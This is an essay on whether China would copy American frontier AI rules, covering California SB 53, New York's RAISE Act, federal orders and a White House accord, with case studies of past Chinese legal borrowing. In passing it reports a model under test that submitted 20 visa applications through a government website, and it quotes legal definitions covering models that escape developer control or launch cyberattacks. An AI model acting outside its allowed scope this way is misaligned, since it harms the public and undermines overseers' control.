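# Would China copy American AI regulation, and could US-China talks bring the two countries' rules together?

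## The question and the American rules it concerns

Most of the companies that train the world's most capable AI models are in the United States and China. Each government regulates its own companies, under separate laws and for partly different reasons. There are two claims about whether this could change. One is that China would adopt American-style AI rules if the United States passed them, without any negotiation. The other is that talks between the two governments could bring about convergence, meaning that the two countries' rules or practices would become more alike over time, without either country having to go first. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a forum for such talks, the AI Dialogue.

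The claims matter because American politicians often ask what China would do before they regulate. In May 2026 President Trump was about to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, but he cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. "We're leading China," he told reporters, and he said he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead. The order he signed twelve days later gave the government up to 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the draft. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, recounts the cancellation in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) and writes that opponents of AI regulation constantly invoke competition with China. The argument is not new. Axios' *China races ahead of U.S. on AI regulation* (2023) found that many people in the technology industry saw China's head start in rule-making as an American advantage,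 because they expected the rules to slow Chinese firms down.

Suppose that worry is right, and safety rules do slow a country's developers. Then an American rule costs the United States ground only for as long as Chinese developers escape a similar burden. If China copied the rule, most of the cost would go away. A negotiated likeness would do the same job, provided each side could tell whether the other was keeping to it. (Sheehan thinks the worry itself is mistaken, in which case the case for American rules doesn't hang on either claim.)

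Testing the claims requires knowing which American rules they refer to, and "US-style regulation" has no single text. Since 2023 the phrase could have meant a presidential order no longer in force, either of two state laws, a second presidential order that sets up voluntary testing, or a short pledge signed by six companies. These differ in whom they cover, what they call for and whether they are binding.

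### Frontier models, compute thresholds and frontier safety policies

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. A model that led the field in 2023 is ordinary now, but legislators need a criterion stable enough for companies to know whether a law covers them. They usually use a compute threshold, which triggers legal requirements when the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model passes a set level.

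Most American texts set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip performing 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years at full speed to reach it, and 10,000 such chips would need about 116 days. The threshold therefore covers large industrial training runs but not university laboratories or most start-ups.

A compute threshold is convenient because a developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross it, and no regulator has to examine the model first. But it measures the computing power used to train a model rather than what the model can do, so a team that trains more efficiently can build something just as capable and stay under the threshold. By Sheehan's account, China's leading companies came to rival American ones in capability while beating them on efficiency. A Chinese copy of the 10^26 threshold would therefore probably catch a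 smaller share of capable models than the original does in the United States.

The third term is the frontier safety policy, a document in which a developer publicly states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A policy might commit the company to check whether a model can give expert-level help to someone building a biological weapon and, if it can, to delay release until certain safeguards are in place. Anthropic published an early one in 2023, before any law required it. California and New York have since made such a document compulsory. California's law calls it a "frontier AI framework", and New York's uses a similar name. Both laws require the company to have a policy and publish it, and the company writes the content.

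### The instruments in order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, introduced the 10^26 figure into American policy as an interim threshold. (An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies, and the next president can revoke it.) The order covered companies training or planning to train a model above the threshold, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to tell the federal government about the training run, how they protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of their red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit dangerous behaviour from the model. These duties were formally binding because Biden based them on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. But the order set no standard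 that a model had to pass. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

California acted next, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect in January 2026 and was the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute uses the same 10^26 threshold and reserves its heavier duties for "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a frontier safety policy, update it every year, and send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*, an official analysis of the bill, also lists transparency reports, protection for employees who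 report violations, and a duty to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Incident reports are normally due within 15 days. The listed duties do not include an outside audit. Penalties run up to $1 million, according to the bill-tracking site BillTrack50.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and looks much like California's law, with the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk, which Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes, gives a good idea of what American legislators fear. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The frontier model must contribute to the harm by giving expert-level help with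 a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York is stricter than California on several points. Large developers must register with a new state office, which opened its portal on 10 November 2026. Every frontier developer, large or not, has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, though the reports are exempt from the state's public records law. A first violation can cost $1 million and later ones $3 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

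Illinois has a similar law that takes effect in 2027, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) treats the three together as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Newsom had presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework. So there is some evidence that American frontier rules can spread, but so far only from one American state to another, which is much easier than spreading to China.

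It is unclear how long the state laws will last. A presidential order of December 2025 targeted state AI laws, and Lathrop GPM's *New executive order signals evolving federal approach to AI* describes the federal policy of June 2026 as building on that order. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bipartisan discussion draft in Washington that same month proposed a federal framework that would temporarily override some state AI laws. If Chinese officials based rules on SB 53, they would be using a law that Congress might override.

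The federal order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute threshold. It tells agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence service, then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Press accounts often describe this as 30 days before public release, but the period ends earlier, when selected outside organisations get the model. All of it is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading the section as authority for any compulsory licence or permit. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis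 by a lobbying firm, calls the order a scaled-back version of the May draft and a workable starting point.

The agencies had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On 9 September, more than a month after that deadline, a group of advocates asked the president to publish it. Their *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process for reviewing frontier systems.

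Last comes the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. The name promises more than the document holds, since "super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, point out. The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

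1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that keep models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives everyone's reports.

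The Accord creates no legal requirement, but it leaves room for later laws or regulations. Trump called it "morally binding". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read it as Washington settling on industry self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it and told reporters it was only "a start".

The companies got deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The date for the board committee is the least firm. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, quotes the White House as saying that the companies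 "will aim to" have the committee meet by the end of January. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. A company could therefore hire an auditor on 31 December and meet every deadline before the auditor had examined any of its models.

One further measure falls between binding and voluntary. In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website. The task force then told AI companies to report and fix such incidents, and described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. It named no penalty and no means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The measure may work anyway,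 since few AI companies want a quarrel with the White House, but it contains very little legal text for China to copy.

| Instrument | Publish a policy | Test | Report incidents | Accept audit | Pay penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden order (October 2023 to January 2025) | No | Share red-team results with the government | No | No | None in the order itself |
| California SB 53 (from January 2026) | Yes, with yearly updates | Assess catastrophic risk under the company's own policy | Yes, normally within 15 days | No | Up to $1 million |
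| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Yes | Under the company's own policy | Yes, within 72 hours | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| June 2026 order | No | Voluntary government access, up to 30 days | No | No | None |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Roadmap for controls only | Internal monitoring | Only under the separate October directive | Yes, by pledge | None |

None of the rules in the table provide for both outside audits and fines. The states can fine a developer, and the Accord provides for outside audits.

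### What a Chinese regulator would have to choose between

China would first have to choose between federal and state rules if it wanted to copy American AI regulation. The federal measures carry the president's authority but are voluntary. China already makes companies test generative models before public release, and Sheehan judges those requirements far more burdensome than anything in either version of Trump's order. Replacing China's rules with a copy of the June order would therefore be deregulation. The state laws are binding, which makes them the likelier model, but only two or three states have passed them, and the federal government may override them.

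The official would then need a test for which models and developers the rules cover. The 10^26 compute threshold is easy to copy, but it may miss efficient Chinese models. The June order's test is based on what a model can do, which seems better suited to China, but the benchmark is classified, so foreign governments can't copy the threshold. The revenue test would exempt a very capable laboratory with modest sales from the heavier duties.

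The American rules also differ in who sees the results. California and New York make companies publish their policies and send incident reports to a state office. Under the June order, the security agencies see the results, and under the Accord, mostly the company's own board does. These rules reflect different views of who should watch an AI developer, and a regulator that combined them all would be writing a rule that no American government has written.

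SB 53 requires a frontier safety policy and defines the catastrophes it covers, but the hardest part, deciding on the tests, danger levels and promised responses, is left to documents that OpenAI, Anthropic and their competitors wrote for themselves. China could copy the statute word for word and let Chinese developers write their own policies, but then two companies under identical statutes might run quite different tests. If China also adopted the American companies' tests and danger levels, it would be copying corporate policy, which the companies can revise whenever they like.

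## What copying foreign regulation means and what China has copied before

The claim that China would follow American regulation means that American rules would lead China to pass rules it would not have passed otherwise. Suppose China required its largest AI developers to publish frontier safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, as New York's law does. China might have copied New York, but Chinese officials also worry about accidents and could have written the same rule without reading New York's.

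Political scientists distinguish policy diffusion from convergence. Diffusion is the process by which one government's policy choice changes the chance that another makes the same choice. Convergence is similarity, whatever its cause, so two countries can converge without diffusion. Gilardi (2016) points out that diffusion researchers are more interested in the process than the outcome. *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, by Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett, takes independent decision-making as the null hypothesis. It is sensible to start with China the same way, by assuming that it makes its own decisions unless there is evidence of diffusion.

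### Four explanations for a similar rule

Wholesale copying means adopting nearly all of another country's rule, including its scope, definitions, duties and enforcement. Selective borrowing means taking particular tools or wording from a foreign rule and fitting them to domestic aims. Independent invention means that two governments facing the same problem write similar rules without either influencing the other. Sometimes a company follows a foreign law to sell abroad and, for convenience, behaves the same way at home, even though its own country has no such rule.

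| Explanation | Evidence in the text | Evidence in the drafting history | Evidence in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale copying | Scope, definitions, duties and penalties nearly all match | Officials start from the foreign text and change little | Similar bodies punish similar conduct |
| Selective borrowing | Some tools or wording match, while others are missing or replaced | Drafters discuss the foreign rule and reject parts of it | Officials use the borrowed tools for domestic aims |
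| Independent invention | The purpose matches, but the wording and arbitrary details don't | Work began before the foreign rule, or shows no trace of it | Domestic practice explains it |
| Compliance with foreign law | No domestic rule exists | The company made the decision | Only the foreign regulator can punish a breach |

Similar wording is the easiest evidence of copying to find, but it is weak on its own because governments with the same goal often write similar rules. Any two governments that want to reduce smog, for example, will limit nitrogen oxides from car exhausts. A shared detail is stronger evidence if it is arbitrary, like the compute threshold of 10^26 operations. No known danger begins at exactly that number, so if it appeared in a Chinese regulation, it would almost certainly have come from the United States.

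Dates also help, but less than one might expect. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether European AI rules would spread, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) note that a rule can influence other countries before anyone has adopted it, because foreign officials follow the debate. They recommend tracing the route by which the influence travelled, which can be difficult. For example, California passed a law on disclosing bots in 2018, and in January 2022 China proposed that providers disclose when content is AI-generated. Siegmann and Anderljung suspected a link but found no evidence of one, so by the tests above nobody can yet call the Chinese rule a borrowing.

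### Learning, competition, imitation and coercion

Most of the literature uses four mechanisms to explain why one government acts on another's influence. *Theorizing policy diffusion* (Blatter, Portmann and Rausis, 2021) calls them widely accepted but criticises them as a patchy set. They are useful here because they lead to different predictions about China.

Governments learn when officials adopt a policy because they judge that it worked elsewhere. They imitate when officials mainly want to resemble the government that has the policy. In *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, Shipan and Volden (2008) compare learning to a child avoiding a hot stove after seeing somebody burned, and imitation to a child jumping off the garage roof because an older brother did. Governments can also respond to economic competition, since a neighbour's rule can send business across the border in either direction,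 or to coercion through sanctions, trade pressure or conditions on aid.

Shipan and Volden tested all four mechanisms on the antismoking rules of the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. For learning, they checked whether a city became more likely to act once many others in its state had done so. For imitation, they looked at what its nearest larger neighbour had done. They measured competition by economic spillovers to nearby cities, and coercion by state laws that covered or overrode the city's own. They found evidence of all four. Imitation faded soonest, and large cities were better at learning, less afraid of losing business and less inclined to imitate. Cities differ from national governments, but if the finding about size applies to countries at all, a government as big as China's should be more of a learner than an imitator.

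The American state laws are too new to have produced many results for China to learn from. Chinese officials can study how the laws were written, but they will have to wait to see whether the laws prevent harm.

Competition may well discourage China from copying American rules. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies*, by the sociologist Frank Dobbin with Beth Simmons and Geoffrey Garrett, summarises the view of competition theorists that countries attract investment and sell exports by lowering the cost of doing business. The paper is about liberal economic policy, but the logic applies to safety rules too. If an American rule raised costs for OpenAI and Google, a Chinese government that cared only about market share would have a reason not to match it. The exception is a rule that becomes more valuable when others share it, such as a technical standard.

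Imitation would require Chinese officials to want to look like American regulators, which seems doubtful. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Zhang describes China as the first country to write comprehensive rules for recommendation algorithms and for generative AI. Washington has leverage for coercion through advanced chips, but its chip controls have aimed to limit Chinese computing power rather than to change Chinese safety law.

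### The Brussels Effect and a possible Washington one

The best-known theory of how one jurisdiction's rules spread to others is the Brussels Effect, a term coined by the law professor Anu Bradford for the European Union's power to regulate global markets. *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021) distinguishes two versions. In the de facto version, companies adjust to EU rules to sell in Europe and then follow them everywhere, because running one system is cheaper than running several. In the de jure version, foreign governments pass EU-style laws.

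Bradford gives five conditions for the effect, and an American AI rule would need to meet all of them to reach China through the market.

**Market size.** The regulating country's market must be too large for foreign companies to give up. The American market is big enough in most industries, but the US and China are largely closed to each other's most advanced AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic don't officially offer their models in China, and Zhang reports that by February 2023 Chinese authorities had barred Tencent and Ant Group from building ChatGPT into their platforms. American developers therefore can't carry American practices into China with their products. A Chinese developer has some reason to comply with American law if it wants American customers, but none if it sells mainly at home.

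**Regulatory capacity.** A government needs institutions that can write and enforce detailed rules. The United States has many such institutions, but the ones for frontier AI, such as New York's registration office, are mostly new and untested.

Companies tend to follow the strictest regulator's rules everywhere, since meeting them usually means meeting everyone else's. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung thought a "Washington Effect" was unlikely because they didn't expect American law to be stricter than European law. American law wouldn't be stricter than Chinese law either, since China already requires tests before release. However, a law can still have this effect on the specific matters where it is strictest, and an American law could be strictest on one, such as public disclosure of tests for weapons-related abilities.

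The rule must apply to **targets that can't move**, such as consumers, rather than to capital, which can leave. A rule about selling models to Americans would meet this condition. A rule about training runs would meet it less well, because developers can train outside the US, as Chinese developers mostly do.

**Products that firms can't easily divide.** Bradford considers this the most important condition in her theory. The obstacle to selling separate versions in different markets can be legal, as with a global merger, which can't go ahead in one country only. It can also be technical or financial.

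Whether an American AI safety rule also changes what Chinese users get depends on which part of the product it affects. Siegmann and Anderljung argue that separate versions are expensive when compliance changes a model's training, but cheap when it changes only the interface. Suppose a Chinese company finds that its model is too helpful to someone trying to build a bioweapon, and retrains it to satisfy an American law. If the company serves the same model at home, Chinese users get the safer version too. If it only adds a filter to its American service, the Chinese service stays the same. A duty to report incidents to a Californian office is even easier to confine to California. Companies also know how to make separate versions, because they already do so for the Chinese market.

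The de facto route therefore looks weak, mainly because of a lack of market access. The de jure route doesn't need market pressure, because a government can choose to copy a foreign rule if it finds the rule useful. Siegmann and Anderljung call this the blueprint channel and judge that it regularly influences Chinese regulation. Their examples, all based on European models, are data protection, chemicals, toy safety, competition, mergers and labels on genetically modified food.

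### The privacy law of 2021

China's Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), which took effect on 1 November 2021, is the most familiar case. People often call it China's version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law in force since 2018. Creemers and Webster (2021) translated the full text in *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, and it has much in common with the GDPR.

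The EU's GDPR and China's PIPL apply to foreign companies under nearly the same two conditions: the company offers products or services to people inside the territory, or it analyses their behaviour. Both laws let people see, correct, delete and transfer their data. They also require an impact assessment before risky uses of data, and require foreign companies to appoint a local representative. The GDPR's maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The PIPL's maximum for grave violations is 50 million yuan or 5% of annual revenue.

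The PIPL also differs from the GDPR. The GDPR lets a company process personal data without consent if it has a "legitimate interest" that outweighs the person's own, but the PIPL has no such ground. It has others that the GDPR doesn't list separately, such as managing staff under lawful labour rules. *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an intense debate over the GDPR's alternatives to consent during work on an earlier Chinese privacy standard. The drafters chose a list of exemptions from consent instead. This fits the drafting test for selective borrowing, because they knew the foreign rule and decided to do something else.

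The PIPL also makes some companies store data inside China, forbids them from giving it to foreign courts or police without approval, and allows Beijing to retaliate against countries that discriminate against China on data protection. The GDPR requires independent supervisory authorities, whereas the PIPL puts the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet and AI regulator, in charge. The CAC and the office of the Communist Party's cyberspace commission are one organisation with two names. NPC Observer's legislation-tracking page, *Personal Information Protection Law of the People’s Republic of China*, lists that office among the law's principal drafters.

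The PIPL binds the state but gives it wide exemptions. Article 33 applies the law to state bodies, and Article 34 forbids them to go beyond what their legal duties require, so Siegmann and Anderljung are wrong to write that it puts no restraints on government use of data. The legal research service DataGuidance likewise treats public bodies as covered by both the PIPL and the GDPR. However, a state body may use people's data without telling them if the notice would interfere with its work, and those people then also lose the right to see the data. If the body breaks the law, Article 68 leaves it to a superior state body to order a correction and discipline the officials responsible.

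European governments have exemptions too. The GDPR doesn't cover national security, a separate directive governs police use of personal data, and each member state decides whether regulators may fine public bodies. On paper, the two laws are more alike than people usually suggest. The larger difference is in who checks the government. In Europe an independent authority and the courts can do so, while in China the state supervises itself.

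China was considering a privacy law well before the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. DigiChina's *China’s Draft Privacy Law Both Builds On and Complicates Its Data Governance*, from a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, traces the effort to 2003, when the State Council commissioned early work on such a law. A personal information law was also on the legislature's five-year plan for 2008–2013. But the GDPR clearly shaped the text that China eventually passed.

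Li and Chen (2023), in *From Brussels Effect to Gravity Assists*, argue that China used the GDPR as a template much as a spacecraft uses a planet's gravity, to speed up or change course on the way to somewhere else. They expect the Chinese and European systems to agree on principles but differ considerably in practice. DigiChina's *Personal Data, Global Effects* had similarly read the draft law as a third way between the American and European approaches that protected consumers and kept the state's surveillance powers. By the tests above, the PIPL is selective borrowing on a large scale.

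### Car rules from Brussels and Sacramento

China came closest to wholesale copying in its vehicle emissions rules. From about 2000, it introduced national limits for new cars in stages, China 1 to China 5, which closely followed Europe's Euro 1 to Euro 5 several years later. They regulated the same pollutants, largely with the same limits and test procedures. The European system was convenient to adopt because Volkswagen and other European companies were building cars in China and already had engines that met the European limits. The rules took longer to produce results on the road, partly because Chinese fuel contained too much sulphur for the newer exhaust equipment.

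China 6, a vehicle emission standard published in 2016 and phased in from 2020, went further than the European standards China had been copying. Its stricter stage allows petrol cars to emit 35 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, while Euro 6 allows 60. It also adopts an American requirement that cars capture fuel vapour during refuelling. A government can therefore copy foreign rules for 15 years, build its own expertise and industry, and then go further than the original rules.

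China looked to California for its rules on electric cars. Since 1990 California has required carmakers to sell a share of zero-emission vehicles, and companies that fall short can buy credits from those with a surplus. China announced its own credit system in September 2017, and its formula for a battery car's credits has the same form as California's. California's formula, for model years from 2018, was 0.01 times the range in miles plus 0.5, with a maximum of 4. China's was 0.012 times the range in kilometres plus 0.8, with a maximum of 5. A car with a range of 300 kilometres, or about 186 miles, would earn 4.4 credits in China and about 2.4 in California, leaving aside differences in how the two measure range. The two governments are unlikely to have chosen the same form independently. One possible route for the influence is a joint policy laboratory that the University of California,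 Davis, and a Chinese state-backed automotive research centre set up in 2014.

China changed the purpose of the credits as well as the numbers. California wanted cleaner air, and China shared that aim but also wanted to import less oil and build an electric-car industry that could beat foreign companies. It has largely succeeded. China also linked the credits to its fuel-economy rules, so that a company could use surplus electric-car credits to make up for petrol models that used too much fuel.

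China modeled its car credits on an American state law that the federal government had never adopted. California's AI law, SB 53, is also a state law, and the car credits show that this alone wouldn't stop Chinese officials from copying it.

### The competition law of 2007

China passed its Anti-Monopoly Law in August 2007, after more than a decade of drafting. The evidence that it borrowed from foreign law is unusually direct. Siegmann and Anderljung cite Ma Xiuhong, a former vice minister of commerce, who said that China had drawn on European competition law in various respects.

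The Chinese law's structure supports her view. Like EU law, it prohibits agreements that restrict competition but exempts some with wider benefits. It also prohibits abuse of a dominant market position, listing examples such as unfair prices, tying and refusal to deal, and requires companies to notify regulators of large mergers in advance. The maximum fine for the main offences is 10% of the previous year's sales, the same as in the EU.

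Chinese legislators then added provisions for an economy with a large state sector. Article 7 of the 2007 text protects the lawful business of state-controlled companies in industries vital to the economy. Merger reviewers must consider the effect on national economic development, and foreign takeovers that involve national security need a separate review. One chapter deals with officials who abuse their powers to shut out competitors, a common complaint about Chinese local governments.

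China also enforced its competition law in its own way, since a regulator can adopt a foreign list of offences without the courts that restrain how it is used. The first merger China blocked, in March 2009, was Coca-Cola's bid for the Chinese juice maker Huiyuan. In 2021 the regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, or 4% of its domestic sales, for making merchants sell only on its platform. A European regulator might well have objected to the same conduct, but it would have needed years. Zhang writes that China's campaign against its technology companies between 2020 and 2022 moved much faster than American and European regulators, whom slow legislation and judicial oversight often hold back.

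### The rare-earth controls of October 2025

China has also borrowed from American export controls. On 9 October 2025, its Ministry of Commerce announced controls on rare earths that applied well beyond China's borders. Rare earths are a group of 17 metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment, and China refines most of the world's supply.

The United States had long used two rules to control goods made abroad. Under its foreign direct product rule, a chip made in another country can need an American licence if the maker used certain American technology or software. Under its de minimis rule, a foreign product can need a licence if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25%. China's announcement included a version of each. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence for certain goods made with Chinese rare-earth technology, and for certain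 goods in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value.

China's controls also covered companies at least half owned by firms on its restricted lists. The United States had announced its own 50% ownership rule for export controls ten days earlier, on 29 September. China's Export Control Law of 2020 already provided for retaliation and for controls on re-exports, so China had been preparing for some time. But its combination of measures is too similar to the American one for China to have plausibly devised it independently.

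China seems to have learned this technique by being subject to it. Chinese officials had watched American rules cut Huawei off from advanced chips made in Taiwan, and they applied the same technique to a material that American industry needs. The controls worked as leverage. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan at the end of October 2025, and China suspended the controls until November 2026, as Junmin Wang notes in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a DigiChina forum of specialists from May 2026. Paul Triolo, another contributor, describes American companies as caught between two export-control regimes.

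In a sense, the two countries' laws converged, but relations got worse, so similarity between rules isn't valuable in itself.

### Why borrowed laws work differently

Legal scholars have argued about borrowed law since 1974, when Otto Kahn-Freund and Alan Watson introduced the term "legal transplant" at almost the same time. Watson thought transplants were as old as law itself and pointed to the spread of Roman law across Europe. His critic Pierre Legrand replied that transplants are impossible, because a rule is more than its words and has meaning only within the culture that interprets it. Watson thought they were largely arguing about different things. Both have a point about the Anti-Monopoly Law, in which China adopted European wording that Chinese officials then interpreted differently.

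*Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) tests the argument on 49 countries. It classes 10 as origins, which developed their legal systems mainly at home, while the other 39 received theirs from abroad. Of those 39, it counts 11 as receptive because they adapted the foreign law to local conditions or had a population that already knew its principles. The other 28 met neither condition. The paper then compares the countries on an index of how well their legal institutions worked, built from measures such as the efficiency of the courts and the absence of corruption.

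Receptive countries had legal institutions about as strong as those of the countries where the laws originated. Unreceptive countries scored 0.7 standard deviations lower, a gap the study calls the transplant effect. The effect had no direct link with income, but weaker legal institutions were associated with a national income per person roughly 63% lower. How a country had received its law mattered more than whether the law was originally English, French or German.

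The researchers argue that people have to understand a law and find it useful before they will use it or demand courts that apply it well. Japan is their example of a good transplant. Its drafters began with French models in the 19th century, then turned mainly to German law, and left room for local custom. Their example of a bad one is Colombia, which adopted Spain's commercial code almost blindly.

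The sample left out socialist countries, so it contains no result for China, and the data describe whole legal systems rather than single statutes. A correlation across 49 countries also can't rule out that countries with stronger institutions were already better at adapting law. Berkowitz and colleagues do mention one Chinese episode that fits their finding. When China imported the limited liability company in the early 20th century, many firms adopted the label but kept operating as unincorporated family businesses.

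An adapted law tends to work better than a literal copy, but adapting it also changes what it does. If China copied California's SB 53 word for word, the law might go unused. A version that Chinese officials rewrote for their own purposes would be more likely to change what AI companies do, though perhaps not in the way California intended.

Zhang argues that AI legislation in China serves largely to signal the government's priorities and to coordinate companies, ministries and local governments around them. The state makes policy for the AI industry, invests in it, supplies it with data and buys from it. Companies might therefore read a borrowed safety rule mostly as a sign of Beijing's current attitude to growth, and pay less attention to the duties it listed.

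### What China borrows, from whom and why

The four cases have a pattern, but they can't show how often China borrows foreign rules. They are well known because China borrowed something, and nobody has counted the foreign rules that Chinese officials read and ignored.

China has copied technical limits, market-based credit schemes, the framework of consumer and competition law, and methods of economic pressure. Most of the ordinary regulation came from Europe, the electric-car credits came from California, and the export controls came from Washington. China adopted each for its own purposes: cleaner air, a stronger car industry, more control over large companies, and leverage over the United States. It copied most closely when the rule was a number that engineers could measure. It left out the parts that restrained the government, such as independent regulators and strong courts. Siegmann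 and Anderljung expect the same for AI, and think China is unlikely to copy any rule that curbs the state's own surveillance or censorship.

These four cases suggest that Chinese officials would be most likely to copy the tools in an American AI law, such as a test for dangerous capabilities, a threshold or an incident form. They would be less likely to copy a duty to publish safety policies for outsiders to criticise, or to protect employees who report violations. In each case, Chinese officials already had a problem that the foreign rule offered a way to solve. None involved a rule that China adopted simply because the United States had gone first.

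## How China regulates AI and where its rules resemble American ones

China regulated chatbots before the United States did. Its rules took effect in August 2023, two months before President Biden's executive order on AI, and followed earlier Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. China now has a registry, a set of tests and several years of enforcement experience, and its officials will compare any American AI law with these. Some American duties would add little to what China already requires, but others have no Chinese counterpart.

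### Who writes the rules

*China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) gives the fullest account of how the rules come about. It traces the provisions of three regulations back to the people and events behind them. In Sheehan's model, an event such as the release of ChatGPT creates a need for a policy. Communist Party ideology and Xi Jinping's priorities shape how officials understand the problem. Scholars, think tanks, journalists and companies argue about solutions, and ministries and Party bodies turn some of their ideas into rules. These steps don't follow a strict order, and proposals often go back and forth.

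China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms began with the Party's anger in 2017 at ByteDance, whose news apps let software decide what people read. While officials worked on the problem, journalists and academics documented the dangerous conditions of food-delivery workers managed by algorithms, and the final text gained protections for workers. A crackdown on large platforms in 2021 led officials to add limits on price discrimination. Companies also influence the rules. Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a blander name for deepfakes, and the 2022 regulation on the subject uses that term.

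The CAC has led most of this work. It brings its issues to the Party's Central Committee, writes the drafts, and brings in other ministries as co-signatories, which makes enforcement easier. One co-signatory is the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), which also supervises CAICT, a think tank whose experts have worked closely with the CAC. TC260, the committee that writes national cybersecurity and AI safety standards, supplies technical detail. Xi sets the general direction, and no ministry would contradict him, but Sheehan found little sign that he had intervened in particular AI rules.

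Foreign law mostly reaches Chinese policymaking through scholars and think tanks. Chinese analysts had hoped to learn from the European Union's AI Act while writing their own rules, but the Act moved too slowly and they went ahead without it. Sheehan also found that Beijing treats global leadership in AI regulation as a bonus rather than a goal. So Chinese officials will read foreign drafts, but they have little reason to wait for them or to adopt them for prestige.

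The CAC usually regulates one kind of application at a time and issues a new rule when the last one proves inadequate. Its rules on recommendation algorithms created a registry in which developers describe how they train and deploy an algorithm, and its later rules on deepfakes and chatbots use the same registry. Officials can therefore add a single foreign requirement, such as an incident form, fairly easily to a system they already run, but a whole foreign statute would be harder to fit in.

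### How the chatbot rules work

The CAC finished its deepfake regulation on 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The regulation technically covered most chatbots, but it relied mainly on labeling synthetic content, which does little to control what a chatbot writes. In April 2023 the CAC published a draft of a new regulation that required both training data and output to be "true and accurate", a standard no developer of large language models could meet.

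Companies and scholars argued for looser rules and largely got them. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, that July. It requires providers to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and it exempts models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public. The timing probably helped. According to Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025), the government put economic stimulus first after ChatGPT's release, and became much more confident only when DeepSeek's R1 model reached the global frontier in early 2025. If Chinese regulators loosen rules when they feel behind, an American law is more likely to interest them when they think Chinese companies can comply without falling behind.

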